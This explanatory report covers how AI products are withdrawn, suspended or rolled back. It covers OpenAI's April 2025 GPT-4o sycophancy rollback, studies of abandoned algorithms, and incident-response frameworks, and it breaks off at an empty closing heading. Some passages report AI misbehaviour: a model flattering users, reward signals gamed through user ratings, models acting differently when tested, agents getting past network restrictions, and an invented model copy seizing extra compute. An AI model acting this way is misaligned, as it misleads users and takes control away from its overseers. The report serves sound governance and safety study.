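# Withdrawing and rolling back AI products after release, and what it shows about their governance

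## What withdrawal and rollback mean, and who can do them

On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth, its satellite-map service, that let users create realistic but false satellite images of real places by typing a description. Google removed the tool a day later because people were sharing images that appeared to break its policies (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

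A withdrawal, in the broad sense, is any act that takes an AI product, or one of its versions or features, away from some or all of its users after release. Companies do this when a product has harmed people or looks likely to, and sometimes an authority makes them. A withdrawal can be as small as blocking one customer or as large as permanently deleting a model.

People use these terms loosely. Google said it was "rolling back" the Google Earth tool, while Brumfiel's headline used "pauses". Other verbs appear in the titles of Hong (2026), *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, and the OECD's incident database entry, *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026). Strictly, a rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. A suspension is a withdrawal the company means to end, and a discontinuation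 is one it means to be permanent. Google said it was removing the feature while it worked on stronger guardrails, so this was the suspension of a single feature, although someone who saw only the word "discontinues" would have expected the removal to be permanent.

### Forms of withdrawal, from mildest to most severe

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a catalogue of what developers can do when a highly capable model turns out to be dangerous after release. They sort the options into limits on users, limits on frequency, limits on capabilities or features, limits on uses, and shutdown. If one splits shutdown into its varieties and adds regional bans, there are seven forms:

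1. Limits on some users. The developer blocks people or groups with a record of misuse, or does the reverse and admits only named customers. A developer that already has a list of approved customers can cut off everyone else in an emergency and leave, say, a hospital connected.
2. Limits on frequency of use. The developer caps how many requests a user can send in an hour, or how many people or applications can use the model at all. This slows harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation.
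3. Removal of a capability or feature. The model stays, but users can no longer do a particular thing with it, such as customise it through further training or let it set its own sub-goals. The Google Earth tool belongs here. So does Meta's Instagram photo tool, which lasted a week according to Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.
4. A ban on certain uses or regions. The company forbids use where a failure could do serious harm, or closes the product in one country. It can enforce a ban on uses only if it knows who its customers are.
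5. Rollback to an earlier version. Users keep a working product without the latest changes, as when OpenAI took back an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.
6. Suspension. The whole product goes offline for everyone, and the company intends to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues include a strict variant, a moratorium, in which the model stays off until an independent review approves its return.
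7. Discontinuation. The product goes for good. At the far end the company deletes the model and its data, or physically destroys the equipment.

O'Brien and colleagues do not treat rollback as a separate measure. They mention it only under full removal from the market, where they note that a developer may have to pull older versions too if it cannot tell whether reverting would solve the problem. Rollback deserves its own level of response because it usually disrupts users much less than losing the product.

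These forms are only roughly in order of severity. Blocklisting is the mildest step, but a blocked customer loses all access, while a company can suspend or discontinue a single feature instead of a whole product. Companies can also combine the forms. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users find that the model can now run long tasks on its own. Some of them use it in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits.

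A withdrawal also becomes more severe the longer the product has been on the market. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta shut down Galactica, a language model, after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it, because shutting it down would break those products too.

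### The parts that a company can change separately

A chatbot or an image generator has at least five parts that its maker can change separately. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds; a large model has billions of them. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate other software. The interface is what the user sees, such as an app or a button.

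The interface is generally the easiest part to change back. Google ended an image generation feature in Google Earth by disconnecting the image generator, Nano Banana 2. In its statement, Google announced no change to the model.

A company can also edit a system prompt or tighten a filter without changing the model's weights. The model then keeps the capability, and a user who gets around the filter can still use it. Even retraining may not remove it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without deleting its ability to produce them. So when a company says it has "removed" a capability, the model may still have it, depending on what the company changed.

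Restoring the old weights is more thorough but less selective, because it brings back all of the old version's behaviour, including any faults the update had fixed. It also works well only if the old weights still fit the rest of the product. They may not have been tested with a new system prompt and new tools, and checking the model alone would not reveal a mismatch. Under *Statement 35* of an Australian government standard for public agencies, tests before a release must cover the entire system, meaning code, model, data and related components. Under *Statement 36*, agencies should also have a strategy for both rollout and rollback that protects their data from corruption.

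Some effects outlast any change to the product. Google could remove the button but not the screenshots that people had already shared, and withdrawing an AI tool does not recall the emails it has sent. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case because their makers cannot take back the copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

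### Who holds the power to withdraw

The developer has the most direct control as long as customers reach the model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a toy maker whose product had discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to find knives and light matches. Futurism then found several other AI teddy bears on Amazon whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and inferred that OpenAI was reacting to bad headlines, not looking for misuse itself. That may be right, but the sellers' claims could also have been false, or OpenAI may not have known about them. O'Brien and colleagues note that it can be hard for a developer to identify people who use its model through someone else's product.

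A company that builds another firm's model into its product can switch the feature off or change suppliers. But it may not control which version of the model it gets, because the model's developer can update it. *Statement 35* therefore requires Australian agencies to understand automatic model updates and any options to disable them.

App stores, marketplaces and hosting companies control access to products that they did not make. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store worldwide. Sorace (2026) wrote in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* that the removal followed reports of the app's characters sending sexually inappropriate messages to children. Apple also privately warned Elon Musk's company xAI in January 2026 that it would remove the Grok chatbot unless xAI stopped it from making sexualised deepfakes,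 according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, the advocacy group Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that by 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys needed its approval in advance. AI companions for adults stayed on sale, and Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few children's toys.

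Regulators and courts can order a withdrawal even if nobody in the supply chain wants it, though their powers differ between countries. In *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses reported in news articles from three AI incident databases. They put court and regulatory actions in a separate category from a company's own restrictions. When a company changes its governance because a regulator told it to, they record the order and the change separately.

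Anyone judging an organisation's oversight needs to make the same distinction. Apple's removal of Talkie is evidence about how Apple polices its store. The most it shows about Talkie's maker is that the maker had not fixed the problem before Apple stepped in.

### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, it is any measure meant to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to systems already released and covers returning them to the provider and "taking out of service or disabling the use" of them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the EU AI Act's *Article 3* keeps both definitions word for word.

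When a shop stops selling an AI toy, that resembles a withdrawal in the EU sense, but the toys already sold keep working. Getting those back would take a recall. The distinction nearly disappears for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, because the company can cut off new and existing users in one step.

The Act's definition of recall concerns systems "made available to deployers", and a deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, this means a family with a talking toy is not a deployer, so the definition does not clearly cover recalling the toy, though EU product-safety law has separate recall rules for consumer goods. In technology journalism, "deploying" a model often means building it into a product, but the Act calls a company that does that a "downstream provider".

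Everyday usage doesn't follow these distinctions. Journalists use "withdraw", "pull" and "recall" more or less interchangeably, and a recall of a car's software is often just an over-the-air update. It is safer to assume the broad sense of "withdrawal" except in EU legal documents, which use the narrow one.

### Review before release, and release in steps

Pre-deployment review is the testing, assessment and approval that a system goes through before users get it. It can end in a release, a delay, added safeguards or a refusal. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own risk framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected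 systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra did reach that level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions at launch. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. This was not a withdrawal, because the public never had the model.

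O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why review before release misses problems. Testers cannot try every use of a general-purpose model, some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems or determined attackers, and some harms take time to develop. A model might also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. People also find ways to make a model more capable after release, for instance by connecting it to new tools, so the system in use is no longer quite the one that passed review. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) apply a rule from nuclear safety to this situation: no single layer of defence, however strong, should be the only one.

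In a staged rollout, the company releases a version to a small share of users, watches what happens and widens access in steps. It can send a slice of ordinary traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one, an option in *Statement 35*. If the slice is random, its users resemble everyone else, so problems there predict problems at full scale. The company can instead choose the early users. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations so that businesses could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Choosing users gives fewer people access to a dangerous capability, but the developer will learn little from a group of security-minded companies about how teenagers or lonely people will use the product.

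The system that gradually moves users to a new version in a staged rollout can also carry out a rollback by moving them back to the old version, if that version is still running. A staged rollout and a rollback can look alike from outside because in both cases only some people have access. Popchanovska and colleagues classify a restriction as corrective if it responds to an incident and as ordinary operation if the company planned it beforehand.

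Outsiders seldom see a company's internal review, but they see many withdrawals and draw conclusions from them. On the day of the Google Earth launch, Google said it prevented image creation on harmful topics. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, told Brumfiel that he had asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, and that it had refused nothing. Evan Hill, a visual investigator at the *Washington Post*, publicly wondered whether anyone at Google had red-teamed the idea, meaning tried to abuse it before release. The removal a day later could point to careless review, quick and responsible correction, or both.

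Anyone who has to decide on a withdrawal or judge one faces three questions. What does the withdrawal reveal about the oversight behind the product? How much protection does withdrawal offer compared with review before release? Which indicators, such as who noticed the problem first or how long the harmful version stayed available, are reliable enough to use?

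## Noticing harm and deciding to pull back

Before anyone withdraws an AI product, someone has to notice a sign of harm and someone has to check that it is real. A person with authority then weighs the harm of leaving the product running against the downsides of stopping it, and withdraws it if the harm passes some threshold, which may or may not be written down. The time from a public complaint to a decision was two days for one chatbot and several years for some government algorithms.

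### What slows each step

A company notices a harm late if nobody is looking for it. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked staff to look into it. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so the company could not see how common the problem was.

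Checking takes time when the people who see a warning sign don't know what it means. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. These agents were not a released product, but staff who monitor a released product can misread an early sign in the same way.

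Weighing the harm takes longer when stopping would be disruptive. A state that uses an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people receive needs another way to decide if it stops. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials scrambled to set up another process, such as training human assessors, when courts ruled such algorithms illegal. The risk of losing business can also slow the decision. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and said that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Managers with a target like that have a reason to ask for more evidence before they pull a popular version.

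Without a threshold, people also have to argue about how bad is bad enough while the product is still running.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of this case, and the longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updated GPT-4o. Staff trained a base model on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning: the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Teams tested many small changes separately and combined them into one candidate. The candidate then went through four kinds of test:

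- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality.
- Hands-on testing by experienced staff, who talked to the model at length. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations. A bad result could block a launch, but these tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.
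- A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the candidate. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product.

The April candidate, which staff called HH, generally did well in the offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back every day. But some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts, but the company had no pre-release test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

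The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because overruling staff is easier to excuse if they had only a vague unease than if they had already identified the problem.

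OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's subjective impressions, and it chose the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because people often like flattery. A more sycophantic model can get better ratings and more return visits, so the fault appears as an improvement in an A/B test. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training, so OpenAI had partly trained the model to do well on one of the measures it then used to evaluate the model. The company believes that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

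Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's longer account does not list the system message as a cause.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, about three days after the rollout began, it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. The old version was fully back about five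 days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI also had to choose which earlier version to restore. It chose GG, from late March, and told users that this version was "more balanced". Yet Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were therefore using a version that was still sycophantic, though less so than the one withdrawn.

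### Which promised changes OpenAI has reported making

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that takes its title from OpenAI's, had found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. For Willison, the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI promised to change that. It said it would:

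- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good;
- give hands-on testing more weight;
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers before release;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates, and list known limitations when it did.

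The sycophancy tests are the best documented of these changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports that on a set of messages likely to provoke a bad answer, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so the improvement on its own offline test is partly to be expected. The figures from real traffic are better evidence, although OpenAI produced those too.

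Tests for related harms came later. OpenAI had admitted in its second post that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, introduced one test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and another for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The default model from August scored 0.507 and 0.273 on these tests, where 1 would mean that no answer broke OpenAI's policies. An updated version from 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. The company built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often the August model failed in ordinary use. But OpenAI released that model more than three months after its promises, before either test existed.

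OpenAI has since extended its testing. It said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests with simulated users in mental health conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI also tried estimating how often the model would misbehave in everyday use, using real conversations with identifying details removed. This partly addresses a weakness of the 2025 offline tests, which OpenAI said were not broad or deep enough.

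OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about announcements. Its *Model Release Notes* now cover small changes, such as a January 2026 edit to the system prompt that sets a chat model's default personality. An update to ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations, but several updates to the chat models' tone and style between February and May 2026 did not. The notes have no entry for 10 January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the time that one model spends thinking and accidentally lowered a second setting. OpenAI disclosed both changes in its 4 February entry, when it restored the second setting.

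The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which CBS News attributed to safety concerns, shows that the company will hold back a new model, but it doesn't show whether a few testers who disliked a model's tone could stop a launch when the A/B results looked good. The release notes up to August 2026 don't list an opt-in alpha phase, although OpenAI may have run one without listing it.

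### Decisions forced from outside

OpenAI reversed its update within days of the first complaints, but other owners resist for years. Johnson and colleagues studied what eventually persuades them to change course, looking at campaigns against algorithms ranging from chatbots to police facial recognition. They define "abandonment" as a decision by those in charge to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it does or could do. The term covers discontinued algorithms as well as plans dropped before release.

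Johnson and colleagues examined 40 cases, and 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned by the time they wrote. This share is not a success rate, because they picked the cases by hand, looking for a variety of fields and enough public material to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer yielded new themes. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. Quiet withdrawals and obscure failures are probably underrepresented, and public sources may not reveal private motives such as pressure from shareholders.

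Their timelines fall into six phases, which can repeat, overlap or be missing:

1. Discovery: the public learns that an algorithm exists, or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, by testing the algorithm or by requesting records about how it came into use.
3. Dissemination: critics spread what they found, online, in the press or in the street.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds to the critics, willingly or in court.
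5. Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or abandons it, or an authority bans it.
6. Death: the owner moves to something else, and people whom the algorithm harmed may seek redress.

The US National Eating Disorders Association released Tessa, a "wellness" chatbot, in February 2022. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they voted to unionise and meant to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice president of the association accused the activist of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. Two days after the screenshots appeared, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. It decided quickly once the screenshots were public, but Tessa had by then been running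 for 15 months without the public noticing the problem.

Pittsburgh began a predictive policing trial with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017, but the public learned of it only 20 months later, when the researchers published a paper in October 2018. Students filed records requests, but the city did not say that the trial had ended until June 2020, amid the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The city council banned predictive policing that September.

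Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were withdrawn faster than those that organisations use on other people. People who use a chatbot know it exists and can share what it tells them, but someone an algorithm has flagged to the police or a benefits office may never find out.

Publicity often came just before a decision. Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools, and a US senator had contacted the department in between. Zoom users with darker skin complained that the virtual background feature worked badly for them, but the company replied only after one of their tweets went viral. In a qualitative study that gives no figures, Johnson and colleagues write that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response. The pattern is plausible,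 but their choice of well-documented cases may exaggerate it, and severe harm could cause both the publicity and the withdrawal.

Access for auditors mattered because evidence is harder to dismiss than complaints. Several organisations cited Gender Shades, an audit of how accurately commercial facial recognition worked across race and gender, when they paused their sale or use of the technology. Outsiders can test a public chatbot but not a tool that only social workers or police officers can use, so some critics found other ways to gather evidence. When Missouri published plans for an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the algorithm would affect them. In Jordan, the government refused to release the indicators it used to rank families for cash assistance. Human Rights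 Watch interviewed residents from October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023. The government had meanwhile changed the algorithm so that it no longer predicted the size of each payment, but was still using the algorithm when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

Owners who denied a problem mostly delayed action on it. Some produced counter-evidence or attacked the critic personally, and in several cases public anger later made them retract their response. Owners who accepted the criticism at once could act sooner. Twitter immediately promised to work on its image-cropping algorithm after users suspected that it cropped out Black people, and later stopped using it. Critics who settled their complaint with the company in private were less likely to get the problem fixed or the system withdrawn.

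When an owner refused to stop using an algorithm, critics had to go to court or persuade lawmakers. Every algorithm in the study that ended through a court or a regulator's enforcement took much longer to end than the others, often years. In Arkansas, it took three years to end an algorithm that had severely cut many disabled people's home care, and at first nobody in the state could explain the cuts. In Idaho, it took a class action just to make a similar algorithm public, and the lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement. Courts also had to apply laws written without algorithms in mind, such as due process rules. These were presumably the hardest cases to begin with, since owners who are willing to stop rarely end up in court. Johnson and colleagues argue that new laws banning a particular kind of algorithm take far less time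 and money.

### Thresholds fixed in advance and judgement at the time

An organisation can decide in advance what will make it pull back a product, or leave the decision to whoever is in charge when a problem arises. The argument for deciding in advance is that people judge badly under pressure. During an incident, a manager has a launch to defend and competitors to worry about, and can always put off the decision by waiting for more data. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount set in advance. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it.

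AI companies already use thresholds, mainly for decisions before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer takes specific steps once a model reaches a predefined level of capability. Commitments about withdrawal can be much vaguer. One developer committed to pausing development "when necessary" and to considering removing a model from the market as a last resort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that developer's pausing policy at 25% and asked for more detail on what would trigger either step.

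Thresholds work only for things that someone measures. An exchange can use them because everyone can see the price. In April 2025 OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, and the measures it did have supported the launch, so a strict rule based on them would have released the update too. The only evidence against launching was the testers' judgement. Six weeks later, OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. This time the company was already counting content flags, and its automated monitoring had detected a rise.

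A threshold can also tempt people to keep the incident count down, for instance by classifying incidents as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

It seems best to use both a threshold and human judgement, and to let either one stop the product. Crossing the threshold would trigger a withdrawal automatically, and anyone who wanted to keep the product running would have to give reasons in writing. A responsible person could also order a withdrawal earlier, on judgement alone. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is a step in this direction, although it applies to releases, not withdrawals. Using both would cause more false alarms. These are tolerable for a chatbot whose previous version can be restored within a day, but much less so for a system that hospitals or benefits offices rely on, so the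 threshold should be higher where withdrawal itself does harm.

Either approach needs someone who can stop the product. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name the person who owns each decision, and to have used or tested the stop under independent observation or admit that they haven't. They also want protection for people who object, and cite Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the assembly line and nobody may punish them for it. OpenAI's testers in April 2025 could voice doubts, but the decision to launch was not theirs. In its posts, OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch", without identifying who made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposals come from some fifty older institutions, such as referees and bank supervisors, so there is little direct evidence yet of how well they would work inside an AI company.

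American companies have little legal guidance on stopping a running AI system. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), no AI-specific instrument in the United States sets out how to do it. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 recommends controls and audits but has no provision on halting a system.

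## Carrying out the withdrawal

Staff sometimes have to withdraw an AI product before anyone knows the cause of the problem. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on how an AI developer should carry out a withdrawal, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published some recommendations on deactivating AI systems that don't perform as intended. Their framework, *Deployment corrections*, borrows from how computer security teams prepare for break-ins, and they adapted its four stages from the institute's guide to handling security incidents. Ee and colleagues found a similar gap in practice that year, as the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made in July 2023 left a lot of room for more monitoring and incident response after release.

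### The four stages of the framework

In the preparation stage, staff work out how the model could cause a catastrophe, trace each danger to a specific weakness, and set a trigger and a response for each danger. For example, if a model makes biological weapons easier to design, the trigger is evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires similar skills. In response, the company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has dealt with the problem.

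The plan also has to establish who can order a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues set out the options without recommending one. Software can trigger a withdrawal automatically, which makes sense when people would be too slow. In 2012, for example, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. A company can also give many employees the power to act, as Amazon does by letting customer support agents pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

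In the monitoring and analysis stage, developers retest the released model regularly, scan requests and answers for dangerous material, and collect reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and from approved activities, such as security tests, that look like attacks. If there are too many false alarms, staff start to ignore alerts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. An attacker can still escape notice by spreading suspicious actions over a long period.

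Carrying out a withdrawal mainly involves containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading, for example by disabling the account of someone who is designing a pathogen. If that person has already circulated the design, containment has failed for that incident, though restricting access more tightly may prevent the next one. Remediation fixes the cause, which can mean retraining the model and testing whether the repair has broken something else. Meanwhile, the company alerts the authorities and any developers whose models may have the same fault, and helps customers with safety-critical uses switch to a substitute.

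In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, the company decides whether to restore the model, considers compensating customers and reviews why it missed the problem during preparation.

O'Brien and colleagues also invent an emergency that runs through all four stages. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to the question, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. One copy of the model, which a user has asked to develop a universal antiviral, is hijacking requests meant for other copies to get more computing power. Once the share of unsatisfactory answers passes 3%, software cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without them. The company later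 discovers that the model caused the problem, and refuses to restore any earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same.

The plan works in the story, but the alarm is less sensitive than it seems, because only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could mark them as unsatisfactory. The rest go straight into other software. If the limit means 3% of all answers, the alarm trips only when about 30% of answers are bad, even if every person who sees one complains. Essential customers also keep getting bad answers after the automatic cut-off, because they are exempt from it and stay connected to the faulty model.

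### Withdrawal in developers' current policies

Many developers now publish a frontier safety policy, which describes how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares China's rules with the EU's code of practice and recent US state legislation, and finds that governments are converging on the use of such policies. These policies need a usable procedure for withdrawing a model if regulators are going to rely on them.

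OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines "loss of control" to include being unable to reliably shut a model down. OpenAI thus treats the ability to stop a model as a safety matter in its own right, but in an emergency staff would also need to know who stops the model, when and how.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has main sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Anthropic may well have kept the option of restricting a model, but that option no longer has its own heading.

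### Choosing a method

Engineers have five main ways to carry out a withdrawal. How fast each one works depends mostly on what the company has already built.

| Method | Speed | What it leaves unfixed | What it breaks for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Fast, once staff have written and tested the new wording | The weights; users may talk the model out of its instructions | Usually little, though unrelated behaviour can change. Companies that write their own prompts may not get the fix |
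| Adding a filter | Fast if staff only tighten an existing filter, slow if they must build one | The model's capability; reworded requests may get through | Legitimate work that resembles misuse, such as some biology research |
| Switching off a feature | Almost immediate if engineers have built a switch | Other routes to the same model, and whatever users have already made | Any product that relies on the feature |
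| Routing traffic to an earlier version | Fast if the old version is still running with enough capacity; about a day for GPT-4o | Faults that both versions share | Products adjusted to the new version |
| Cutting access | Almost immediate for customers on the company's own servers | The fault itself, and copies elsewhere | Everything that depends on the model |

A company can start with a fast partial fix and follow it with a slower, more thorough one, as OpenAI did when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. The best first step depends on the harm. A limit on requests does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, so a filter or a cut-off makes more sense in that case.

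In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters, and the company can't patch the filters fast enough. It considers keeping its own model available to trusted customers but decides that attackers might break into their accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. Keeping access for some customers also requires being able to tell them apart from the rest, and Anthropic, for one, could not separate its users by nationality.

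Measures that sound mild can still break products. If a developer reduces the amount of text its model accepts, every application that sends longer text stops working.

Routing traffic to an earlier version is the closest of the five to ordinary software practice. Under *Statement 36*, Australian agencies should use load balancers, which divide requests between servers, to shift users between the old and new versions. They should also check that a version is ready before sending anyone to it. *Statement 35* recommends "draining", in which a server finishes the requests it has started before it shuts down. Draining avoids interrupting users during a routine update, but in a withdrawal it also lets the harmful version finish long tasks. Someone should therefore decide in advance when to cut those tasks off.

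Cutting access is the simplest way to withdraw a product and the most disruptive. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that requests to a Gemma 3 model had worked the day before but now returned a "not found" error. Another user with the same problem could still reach the newer Gemma 4 but wanted Gemma 3 back because it had often done the tasks perfectly. Google may have ended the service deliberately, or the service may have failed. Either way, software that depended on it stopped working, and a newer model was not necessarily an adequate replacement.

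### What must exist beforehand

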